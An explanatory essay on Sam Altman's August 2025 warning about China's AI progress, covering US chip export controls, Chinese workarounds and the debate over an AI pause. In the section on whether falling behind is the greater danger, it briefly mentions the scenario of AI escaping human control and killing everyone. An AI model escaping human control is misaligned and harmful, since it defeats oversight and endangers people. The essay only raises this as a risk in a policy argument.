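# Sam Altman's August 2025 warning about China's AI progress

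## What Altman said and how it was reported

In August 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told reporters in San Francisco that he was worried about China and doubted that US export controls would work. These controls ban or require a license for foreign sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. CNBC published the remarks on 18 August. Outlets from India to Hong Kong repeated them, mostly as a warning that the United States may be underestimating China's progress in AI.

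Chips matter in this contest because they provide most of the computing power, or "compute", used to train and run AI models. American companies design the best AI chips, and the US government has tried since 2022 to keep the most powerful ones out of China. Supporters, according to the Associated Press' *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), argue that this slows China enough for US companies to keep their lead. Opponents answer that the rules have loopholes and may push Chinese companies to innovate. The dispute intensified in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its chatbot.

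### The dinner

Altman made the remarks over dinner on Thursday 14 August. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* reports that ten reporters met at Dalida, a Mediterranean restaurant, with Altman, OpenAI's chief operating officer Brad Lightcap, its head of ChatGPT Nick Turley and some of its press staff. Everything up to dessert was on the record, which is rare for a dinner of this kind. OpenAI had a reason to give reporters so much time. A week earlier it had launched GPT-5 and cut off access to the older GPT-4o, to which some users had become emotionally attached. The backlash was the largest in the company's history, and OpenAI brought the old model back within days.

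CNBC called the occasion a briefing, but it was probably the dinner. Telecomlive's *‘Very worried about China’, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, which summarises CNBC's story, places the briefing "last week", over Mediterranean tapas in the Presidio, a former military post in San Francisco that is now a national park site. The Presidio Trust's *Full Service Mediterranean Restaurant to Open this Summer* (2023) announced Dalida's lease in the same park. It is unlikely that there were two on-the-record meetings with small groups of reporters in the same week, over the same cuisine in the same park. At least one writer nevertheless took the briefing for a separate event. Buntz (2025), in *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China as grid strains*, an article for the trade magazine R&D World, listed the dinner first and then "remarks reported Aug. 18–19", and placed the China comment "in one of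 the appearances". The later date is when CNBC published its story.

Axios' *Sam Altman*, a long account of the evening, does not mention the China remarks, and neither does Bloomberg's report, reprinted as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Expects to Spend ‘Trillions’ on Infrastructure* (2025). CNBC is therefore the only source for their wording. There is no particular reason to distrust it, but the room was loud, and the Platformer writer resorted to handwritten notes because a phone could not pick up all of the conversation. The guests' quotations also differ. On GPT-5, Platformer has Altman saying "definitely screwed some things up in the rollout", while Insurance Journal has "totally screwed up some things on the rollout". The meaning is the same, but the difference weakens any argument that depends on a single word of Altman's.

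### China, inference and who is ahead

NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sounds Alarm On China's Next-Gen AI Advances* quotes Altman most fully. The quotations begin with "I'm worried about China", but Altman does not say there whether he is worried about military power, lost customers or something else.

He then turned to "inference capacity, where China probably can build faster". Inference capacity is the computing power available to run finished models for users, as distinct from the computing power used to train them. Altman's claim, which he hedged with "probably", was about the speed of construction. He did not say that China had more of this capacity than the United States. The relayed quotations contain no figures and no reason why China should build faster. Buntz gave China's abundant electricity as a reason, but took it from other reporting.

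Altman probably thought of inference first because OpenAI itself was short of computing capacity. Axios reported that he told guests at the same dinner that most of what OpenAI was then building was for inference. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025), citing the technology site The Verge, reported that he also said the company had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them. A rival that could add data centres quickly would have an advantage in the capacity OpenAI lacked.

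Research and product were the other "layers" he named. A country might discover new methods first but lag in turning them into services that people use, or the reverse. So he did not expect the matter to be "as simple as: Is the U.S. or China ahead?" Some coverage nevertheless presented him as saying which country was ahead. He was more specific six months later, when he told CNBC that Chinese technology companies' progress was "remarkable" and in some areas "near the frontier", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026).

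### The chip rules and his doubt about them

The policy that Altman doubted had changed three days before the dinner, and it had never been a single ban.

President Joe Biden's administration issued its first chip rule on 7 October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), sellers now needed a licence to send China high-performance computing chips, or other controlled goods bound for a supercomputer there. They also needed a licence to supply any factory in China that made chips above a set level of sophistication. If a Chinese company owned the factory, officials would presume that the licence should be refused.

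Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with weaker versions for the Chinese market. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the successive rules and Nvidia's responses. The 2022 rule restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100, so the company cut the speed of data transfer between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold them as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In 2023 regulators began using a chip's total processing performance and performance density as criteria, which covered the new versions too, and Nvidia released the H20. Further rules in 2024 covered advanced memory and more chipmaking tools. In its last days the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme meant to stop China from obtaining compute through third countries, but the Trump administration rescinded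 it.

Trump's officials, by contrast, tightened the rules on the H20. They told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that exports of the chip to China would need a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Nellis and Freifeld's Reuters report, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The order also covered the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD. Many outlets called this a ban. It was formally a licence requirement, but it led Nvidia (2025) to book a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The H20 was slower than Nvidia's other chips at training models, as Nellis and Freifeld noted, but competitive with some of them at inference, the layer on which Altman thought China could build faster.

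In July the US government reversed course, and on 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD could sell the H20 and MI308 in China if they gave the government 15% of the revenue. He called the H20 "obsolete", the Associated Press reported. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, called the arrangement "a dangerous misuse of export controls". On the night of the dinner, the US still restricted the best chips and the equipment for advanced fabs, but had just reopened sales of weaker ones. In December 2025 Trump extended the approach to the H200, a much stronger chip, for a 25% fee, and the government put this into effect in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

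A reporter asked Altman whether it would be reassuring if fewer GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) were reaching China. Malik's *OpenAI's Sam Altman 'Worried' About China's AI Progress* retains the question, and the answer is hard to interpret without it. "My instinct is that doesn't work," Altman replied. "You can export-control one thing, but maybe not the right thing," he said, and "maybe people build fabs or find other workarounds". He added that he would love an easy solution, but his instinct was that this was hard.

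Altman presented his view as a hunch. He reasoned that if a government blocks one input, the buyer will make it at home or find another route. He did not say whether he meant that the controls cover the wrong thing, in which case a better choice of target might succeed, or that determined buyers can work around any controls. His one concrete example was new Chinese fabs, a workaround Washington had foreseen, since the 2022 rule restricted the machines and American expertise that such fabs would need. In the remarks the outlets quoted, he did not call for the government to lift the controls.

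### From quotation to headline

The word "underestimating", which was central to the story, appears in none of the quotations from Altman. NDTV, Malik and the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard all wrote, in their own summaries, that the US "may be underestimating" China. That is a fair guess at what he meant. He was worried and thought the usual question too simple, so he presumably believed that somebody was taking the matter too lightly. But he didn't name anyone, and the word "may" was also the reporters' own.

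Other outlets soon dropped that "may". Windows Central's *I'm worried about China* said Altman warned that China's progress "is being underestimated by the US". Digital Watch's *Sam Altman says US is misjudging China’s AI rise* kept "may be underestimating" in its text but not its headline, and changed inference capacity to "manufacturing capacity". MEXC's *Sam Altman says Trump is underestimating China’s AI threat* (2025), a repost on a cryptocurrency exchange's site, went furthest. Its headline presents the remark as an attack on the president, but the article acknowledges that Altman did not discuss the revenue deal directly, and none of its quotations mentions Trump. Telecomlive put "Very" inside the quotation marks in its headline, although its text describes Altman only as "worried".

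Altman's quoted remark that relying on export controls "doesn't work" is blunter than CNBC's paraphrase, repeated by Telecomlive, that relying on them "alone" is probably not a reliable solution. The paraphrase implies that controls might still help as part of something larger. OODA Loop's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that export controls alone won’t hold back* then presented the milder version as a quote from Altman in CNBC, although it was a reporter's summary.

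Buntz made a smaller edit that changed the meaning more, printing the line as "my instinct is that [export controls] don't work". In CNBC's version, "that" is a pronoun referring to the reporter's question about fewer GPUs. The edit turns it into a conjunction, so Altman appears to be judging the whole policy, including the restrictions on chipmaking machines, rather than one kind of shipment. His next sentence does mention export controls, which gives the edit some basis, but the edited claim is still broader than the one he made.

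### The open-weight models and OpenAI's interest

Altman also discussed two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released because of China days before the GPT-5 launch. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Altman called the models "open source", a looser use of the term because, as MEXC pointed out, OpenAI did not publish the training data or source code. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, according to NDTV, and the smaller runs on devices with 16 gigabytes of memory. They were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

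Without the release, Altman said, the world was heading towards being "mostly built on Chinese open source models". He called this a factor in the decision: "Wasn't the only one, but that loomed large." NDTV names the competitors as DeepSeek and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, though neither name appears in the quoted words. According to MEXC, the release was also meant to support coding agents that run on a user's own machine. Altman's remark about Chinese open source models is the best supported of his comments on China that evening, because OpenAI had acted on it. It also shows specifically what worried him, which was whose models the world's software developers build on.

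That aim is also commercial, because developers who build on a free Chinese model have less reason to pay OpenAI. The company had also been using China as an argument in its dealings with Washington for months. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to protect it from state-level AI bills, in proposals that Fortune (2025) described as making "frequent invocations of China". In May, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) reported his appeal to lawmakers not to hamper the country in its race with China. At the dinner itself, Altman said that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, and the prospect of China building inference capacity faster is a convenient argument for that spending.

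His doubt about export controls fits this pattern less well. OpenAI buys GPUs, which were scarce. Rules that keep them out of China hold back OpenAI's Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers, so on a narrow view of its interests, the company should want the controls to work and to stay. Windows Central noted that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also argued that controls were not the answer, but Huang, unlike Altman, sells the chips and loses revenue when Washington blocks a sale.

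## Was he right about China's progress and export controls?

Altman claimed that Americans underestimate China's progress in AI and that export controls don't work. Either claim could be true without the other, so they need separate tests. Evidence since August 2025 gives little sign that analysts' published estimates of China's progress were too low. Altman was right about chip controls if he meant that they would not stop Chinese developers, but wrong if he meant that they would not slow them down.

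### What Americans assumed in 2025

Altman warned against underestimating China but cited no estimate of its progress, though several had been published. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), which the threat-intelligence company published three months before the dinner, put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones. According to the report, Chinese models might do better at times and in certain sectors, but China was unlikely to take a lasting lead by 2030. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND argued in the same month that Chinese models were closing the gap, but that America's real advantage lay elsewhere. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, cites him for the view that an advantage in compute grows into a broader economic one.

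Those analysts do not seem to have underrated Chinese models. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee on competition with China in April 2026 that the country's top models still trailed by "several months or more". That is hardly shorter than the gap Recorded Future had described a year earlier.

Washington's estimate of Chinese chip production is more likely to have been too low. US officials thought that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Chan reported that Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and that its rival Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 of its own. But these are targets for 2026, so they do not show that the officials were wrong about 2025.

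The forecasters behind "AI 2027", a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, were accused of underestimating China. In *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant complained that their compute forecast all but ignored Chinese chip production. Someone replying on the forecasters' behalf said that Huawei's new system was about half as cost-efficient as what American companies could buy, and that those companies were investing four to five times as much as Chinese ones. The same person saw "a very serious chance" of China overtaking the United States after 2030, when it might have mastered the most advanced chipmaking machines and American data centres might be short of power. Altman's complaint that China is underestimated is more plausible if he was looking that far ahead, but nobody can test it yet.

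In July 2026 Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K2, released Kimi K3, which Zimmermann (2026) described in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* as quickly closing the distance to OpenAI and Anthropic. ChinaTechNews wrote in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) that the model had "rattled Silicon Valley". If it surprised people there, some Americans had probably been underestimating China, even if those who published estimates had not.

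### The lead in months

An analyst can measure a lead in months by finding the date when an American model first reached a certain level on a set of tests and counting the time until a Chinese model matched it. Chan's "several months or more" rests on a wide range of industry benchmarks, including mathematics, reasoning, coding and long tasks. The most recent figure comes from late November 2026, when Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months. That figure is an upper limit and partly a forecast, so it does not mean that the gap had already reached nine months.

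These figures do not show a trend, because they come from different people measuring different things, but in all of them the United States leads by months. If the controls had been useless and China's momentum as strong as Altman feared, the gap should have been shrinking by late 2026. Instead, Ahmed was writing about how it might grow.

Any estimate of the gap in months has two weaknesses. Outsiders test released models, and a company may have a much better one in-house. And if Chinese developers keep up partly by training on the outputs of American models, the gap is a poor guide to how they would fare without that help.

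### How Chinese developers coped

At the dinner Altman had predicted that people would "build fabs or find other workarounds". They have done a good deal of both.

Citing the market research firm IDC, Chan told the committee that Chinese-made chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025. Huawei sold about half of them. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90% of the market. Each Huawei chip is much weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei wires hundreds together into systems such as the CloudMatrix 384, which perform well but use more power for the same work.

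These chips are further along in running models than in training them. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from the open-weight model platform Hugging Face, reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. In December 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reported DeepSeek's statement that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. There is less evidence on training. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is even technically plausible. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, gives one reason for the difference.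 The software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers will probably keep training on Western chips for at least a few years when they can get them.

Chinese companies could use those chips without importing them, because the older rules covered the sale of a chip to China but not the rental of time on the same chip in another country. Moonshot reportedly tried to do this in Europe in early November 2026, when American law still let cloud companies sell compute to Chinese customers (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, for the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

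The White House accused Moonshot of breaking the law as well. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". US rules forbid selling Chinese companies any chip in Nvidia's Blackwell family, and the GB300 belongs to it. According to ChinaTechNews, neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. If Kratsios was right, the company behind the best-known Chinese model of 2026 was able to get around the controls, and still wanted American chips enough to do so.

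Kratsios also accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He said it had copied from Anthropic's Fable and switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted that the administration was defending open-weight models at the same time and objected only to what it considered theft. Moonshot denied the charge. It told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, Calcalist reported. In a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, China's commerce ministry replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too.

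None of these statements shows how much Fable contributed to K3. Chan had earlier told Congress that distillation campaigns were serious but could not fully explain China's progress, since copying improves a model only up to a point and Chinese researchers had published real innovations. Several of these save compute. A "mixture of experts" model, for instance, needs less computation because it uses only some of its parameters for each fragment of text. Another technique, quantisation, stores a model's numbers less precisely. An interviewee told the German broadcaster DW that the chip rules had forced Chinese labs to be "more creative and efficient". Publication limits China's advantage, because American developers can read the same papers, and Chan noted that they were also working on quantisation.

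Nvidia's Jensen Huang makes the most sweeping case against export controls. In May 2025 he called the policy a failure, and he argues that it hands the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's fall from a 90% share of that market supports his argument, though his commercial stake is a reason for caution. Chan, who has no such stake, partly agrees. He told the committee that the controls had pushed Beijing into a national effort to make its own chips and might speed up Chinese chip development in the long run.

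### What the controls cost China

Chan nevertheless wanted to keep the controls. He said they had slowed China's AI development in the near term by making large amounts of compute hard to get, but were unlikely to halt it in the long run. He called them "partial solutions", a milder verdict than Altman's "that doesn't work".

The slowdown is hard to measure because Chinese companies are short of money as well as chips, so some of the difference in compute would exist without export controls. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, Chan said, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

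The effect of export controls is easier to see in chip manufacturing. Chinese factories cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that the Dutch company ASML makes to print the finest circuits. They use older machines and expose each layer several times, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Chan described this as China's main bottleneck in the near term. The leading Chinese factories hoped to raise their advanced output from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but commercial use was probably years away.

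Memory is another constraint, because AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data fast enough. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Meanwhile, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory would widen from almost threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two 2028 ratios puts Huawei's total compute output at about 1% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, a scale nobody has documented, it would reach only about 11%.

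The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses similar arithmetic to argue for keeping the controls. It estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Trump administration now allows H200 sales, so China's computing power depends partly on US export policy.

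A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the renting of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. It requires licences for such chips in overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to those companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the rule that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Because the rule is based on where the chips are and how they are used, it applies even when no chip enters China.

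The first effects of the new chip rule, and of a campaign by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation, are the best available test of whether such measures slow Chinese developers. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas compute. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. One source attributed the delay partly to American safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the launch into 2027.

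Moonshot's figure is conditional, and the rule was only a week old when the story appeared. But these estimates come from people close to the affected companies, and they describe delays of months, comparable to the whole American lead. Asian data centres had also begun to sound out American clients to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times, which suggests the rule is not easy to evade. Z.AI is late with its largest model but still making progress. It meanwhile released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and said that it matched models three or four times that size.

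### Could China build inference capacity faster?

Altman's most specific prediction was that China could "probably" build inference capacity faster. Inference capacity requires electricity, buildings and chips, and China is much stronger in some of these than in others.

China has a clear advantage in electricity, and Altman would have been right if power were the only obstacle. Chan said China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind, and the equivalent of the entire US power grid in four years. American AI companies were warning of an energy shortage in the same period.

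Construction speed is less clear. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to track one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Buildings there have taken about two years on average from the start of shell construction to full operation. The site's computing capacity then grew quickly, from the equivalent of 19,000 Nvidia H100 chips in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. Epoch AI calculates these figures by dividing the peak speed of the installed chips by that of an H100, a method that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses.

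The evidence on chips counts against Altman's prediction. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 has the equivalent of well over a million Nvidia H100 chips. Horinger's computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, a tiny amount compared with what China adds to its grid each year, so a lack of electricity does not explain the site's small size. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less computing for the same power.

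A comparison of the biggest sites is somewhat unfair to China, since a company can run finished models in many smaller data centres. ChinaTalk also argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without better information from the companies that sell it. But China would still need enough chips for all of those sites. DeepSeek serves users on Huawei hardware, which shows that domestic chips can run its models, but not that China has enough of them. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (January 2026) described Chinese industry figures who were worried about the compute gap.

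So far, Altman has been right about China's ability to supply power and probably wrong about how fast it can turn that power into inference capacity. China's chip shortage comes largely from restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory, which counts against his doubt that export controls work.

### Altman's later assessments

Altman's own view of China's progress has changed since the dinner. At an AI summit in India in February 2026, he called that progress "remarkable." eWeek reported that he found the advances "amazingly fast" in many fields but thought Chinese companies still trailed American ones in some.

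By October he sounded more confident about OpenAI's position. According to a condensed Chinese version of the interview on the site Huxiu, he told Politico that the company's best internal model was far ahead of any Chinese company's, and that chip controls reflected the thinking of an earlier era. The claim about the model may well be correct, since American companies hold back stronger systems than they sell, but outsiders cannot test it. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Americans are underestimating China, unless the danger lies in chips, energy or the spread of open-weight models rather than the quality of the best model.

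Altman's view of export controls has changed less than OpenAI's. In March 2025, five months before he told reporters that the controls didn't work, the company told the Trump administration that it supported "strict export controls" on China. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*, describes how OpenAI retreated from that position. The policy framework it proposed in June 2026 had one line in favour of stronger controls and did not name China. By October, congressional aides and lobbyists were telling Politico that the company had stopped pushing for controls, just as members of Congress wanted its help to add new chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Anthropic, by contrast, backed several of the chip-control bills.

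OpenAI now has commercial reasons to stay quiet. Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in the company in February 2026, and in August agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of an Ohio data centre that OpenAI will lease. One lobbyist gave a political explanation instead, saying that nobody in the industry wanted to challenge the president. Either reason would help explain the silence in 2026, but they don't explain very well the doubt Altman expressed in August 2025, when the investment was still six months from completion and OpenAI's stated policy was the opposite of what he told the reporters.

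## The argument that China will never pause

Altman's claims about China also bear on a dispute he did not raise in the quoted remarks: whether the United States can afford to slow AI development. Opponents of a slowdown often reply that China would simply carry on and win. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. China can build AI as capable as the best American models.
2. Other countries cannot prevent it from doing so.
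3. China will not stop of its own accord.
4. Falling behind China would be worse than the risks of continuing.

The conclusion is that the United States should not slow down.

Altman's worry about China's progress supports the first premise and his doubt about export controls supports the second, though only as one well-informed person's opinion. He said nothing about whether China would stop, or whether losing the lead would be worse than the dangers of the technology, so someone could accept everything he said that evening and still want a slowdown.

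Few documented arguments against a pause cite Altman's dinner remarks. In September 2026 several leading American politicians argued that slowing down would help China, but their reported statements do not cite the remarks.

The argument applies mainly to a unilateral pause, in which one country or company stops or slows down regardless of what others do. It is much weaker against a mutual pause, in which each side holds back only if the other does and there is some way to check compliance.

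### Who makes the argument

In March 2023 technology executives and academics signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing advanced AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *A top venture capitalist says China’s ability to take risks*). He wanted the industry to meet quickly and agree on guardrails instead. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, also thought a slowdown would make America lose the race, because China could "take many more risks, make many more errors". Khosla suspected that Elon Musk, one of the first to sign, wanted time to catch up.

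The argument became prominent again in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). Several industry leaders, including Altman, then said they would welcome a slower pace.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said on CNN on 13 September that he rejected an AI moratorium "because China will overlap us", according to ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Two days later he told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", and that this would have serious consequences for national security. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) also quotes him as saying about the companies,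 "If they want to slow it down, they should."

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a similar position. The Houston radio station KTRH's *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026) reported his view that companies were free to halt. Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026) quotes him telling the companies, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility". Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), which cites Reuters and appeared in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Bessent wanted AI labs held accountable but also thought it important to stay ahead of China.

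This tolerance of voluntary pauses is hard to reconcile with the argument about China. If a three-month halt by American developers would help China, it would do so whether Congress ordered the halt or the companies chose it. A voluntary halt would help China less only if fewer companies joined or if they could end it sooner.

Bessent was also the bluntest about the consequences of losing. "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," he said in April 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

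President Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI wins." He told reporters on 13 September that the United States was "leading by a lot", and the next day he wrote that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres, ABC News reported. Days earlier he had rejected the idea that AI could threaten humanity and said his priority was to stay ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026).

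### Altman's earlier appeals to competition

Altman had used the contest with authoritarian countries as an argument about a year before the dinner. In a Washington Post article in July 2024, he described a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI that authoritarian governments would use to "cement and expand their power". "There is no third option," he wrote, and warned that American leadership was "far from guaranteed". *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) lists what he wanted done: better security, many more data centres and power plants, international norms for developing and deploying AI, and a policy on export controls and foreign investment.

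He made the same appeal to the Senate in May 2025. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), he called for steps to ensure that "an American-led version of AI" prevails over "an authoritarian one". The statement does not name China or ask Congress to hold back on regulation, but it promotes Stargate, a $500 billion programme of American data centres that Altman had announced with Trump and the heads of Oracle and SoftBank.

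When asked how close China was, Altman said the American lead was "not a huge amount of time" and that keeping it would take "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Goldman reported. Two years earlier, he had urged Congress to create an agency to license and audit powerful models.

Altman goes further in these statements than in his dinner remarks, treating an authoritarian lead as a disaster and a slowdown as a risk. But he was arguing about regulation, and his written testimony does not settle whether China would ever agree to a pause.

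### Would China carry on alone?

DMMF, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that "If we don't build AGI, then China will" had become a stock reply that nobody seriously challenged. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. DMMF doubted that China would build it if Western developers stopped, because China had trouble obtaining chips, had little record of cutting-edge research, and might find that AGI threatened the ruling party.

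The replies were divided. One person thought China's leaders were already concerned about global catastrophes. Another, who had spent almost a decade in the country, said that Beijing lost nothing by calling for restraint while it was behind. A third asked why the leadership would fear a technology that already helped it stay in power.

Recent Chinese models have weakened DMMF's doubts about China's ability, but China's intentions are still uncertain. The most useful reply was that China could probably build AGI in a century, but very likely not in a year. Supporters of a short American pause can accept China continuing its work as long as it remains behind until the pause ends.

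In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander says he thinks China has chosen to be a "fast follower". On this account, it accepts that its models will trail America's by a year or two for about a decade, copies what it can, and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. He thinks Chinese leaders would not tolerate such a gap if they expected AI to start improving itself and far surpass human abilities. If he is right, China will not stop, but it also isn't racing towards the systems that most worry advocates of a pause.

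Bessent's own comments count against the word "never". He told CNBC in May 2026 that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He said again in June that the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", according to an article posted by Senator Banks's office (2026).

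That is an argument against a unilateral pause, which would give away bargaining power, but it assumes that China can be bargained with. Johnson also expected Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to "make commitments to one another", although he rejected an international agency to regulate AI. Beijing's own statements are better evidence than either man's guess about whether it would agree to slow down.

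### Is falling behind the greater danger?

Bessent and Trump described what America would lose if China won. To show that losing to China would be worse than continuing to develop AI, they would also have to estimate the danger of continuing, and Trump dismissed that danger. If AI escaped human control and killed everyone, as Coxon says it might, the nationality of the company that built it would hardly matter.

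One serious argument against an American pause is that China would build the same dangerous system anyway. A pause would then not remove the danger, and might leave decisions about it to a less careful government. But this assumes that China would catch up during the pause. If America stayed ahead, it could spend the extra time on safety and still reach the dangerous stage first. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of the lead a slowdown would use up, which depends heavily on the kind of slowdown.

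### What safety rules would cost

Alexander accepts that America should want to win but argues that safety rules cost too little to decide the race. He estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, which he equates to a lead of one to two years. The laws he discusses, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mainly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

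He estimates that testing would cost a company such as OpenAI about $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25–75 billion needed to train GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that delay, staffing and added complexity would bring the total closer to 1% of the training cost. He allows another 1% for likely later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. A 2% increase in training costs would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8 times.

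Alexander does not convert this loss into time, but his figures allow a rough estimate. If the lead grows with the logarithm of relative compute, and each tenfold increase is worth 12 to 24 months, a 2% loss would shorten the lead by about three to six days.

He adds that the rules might even help America in the race. Companies that secure their models against theft also keep out Chinese spies, and modest rules now might prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher rules.

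The best answer to Alexander is that a rule's cost in money is a poor measure of the delay it causes. Paying for more testers does not recover three months spent waiting for permission to train or release a model. Alexander partly concedes this, saying that ten rules that each added 10% to costs might tip a close race. By the same conversion, those rules would cut the American advantage to less than fourfold and use up five to ten months. He also says that China would become a relevant objection if strict rules arrived just as China solved its chip shortage, which he expects in the 2030s at the earliest.

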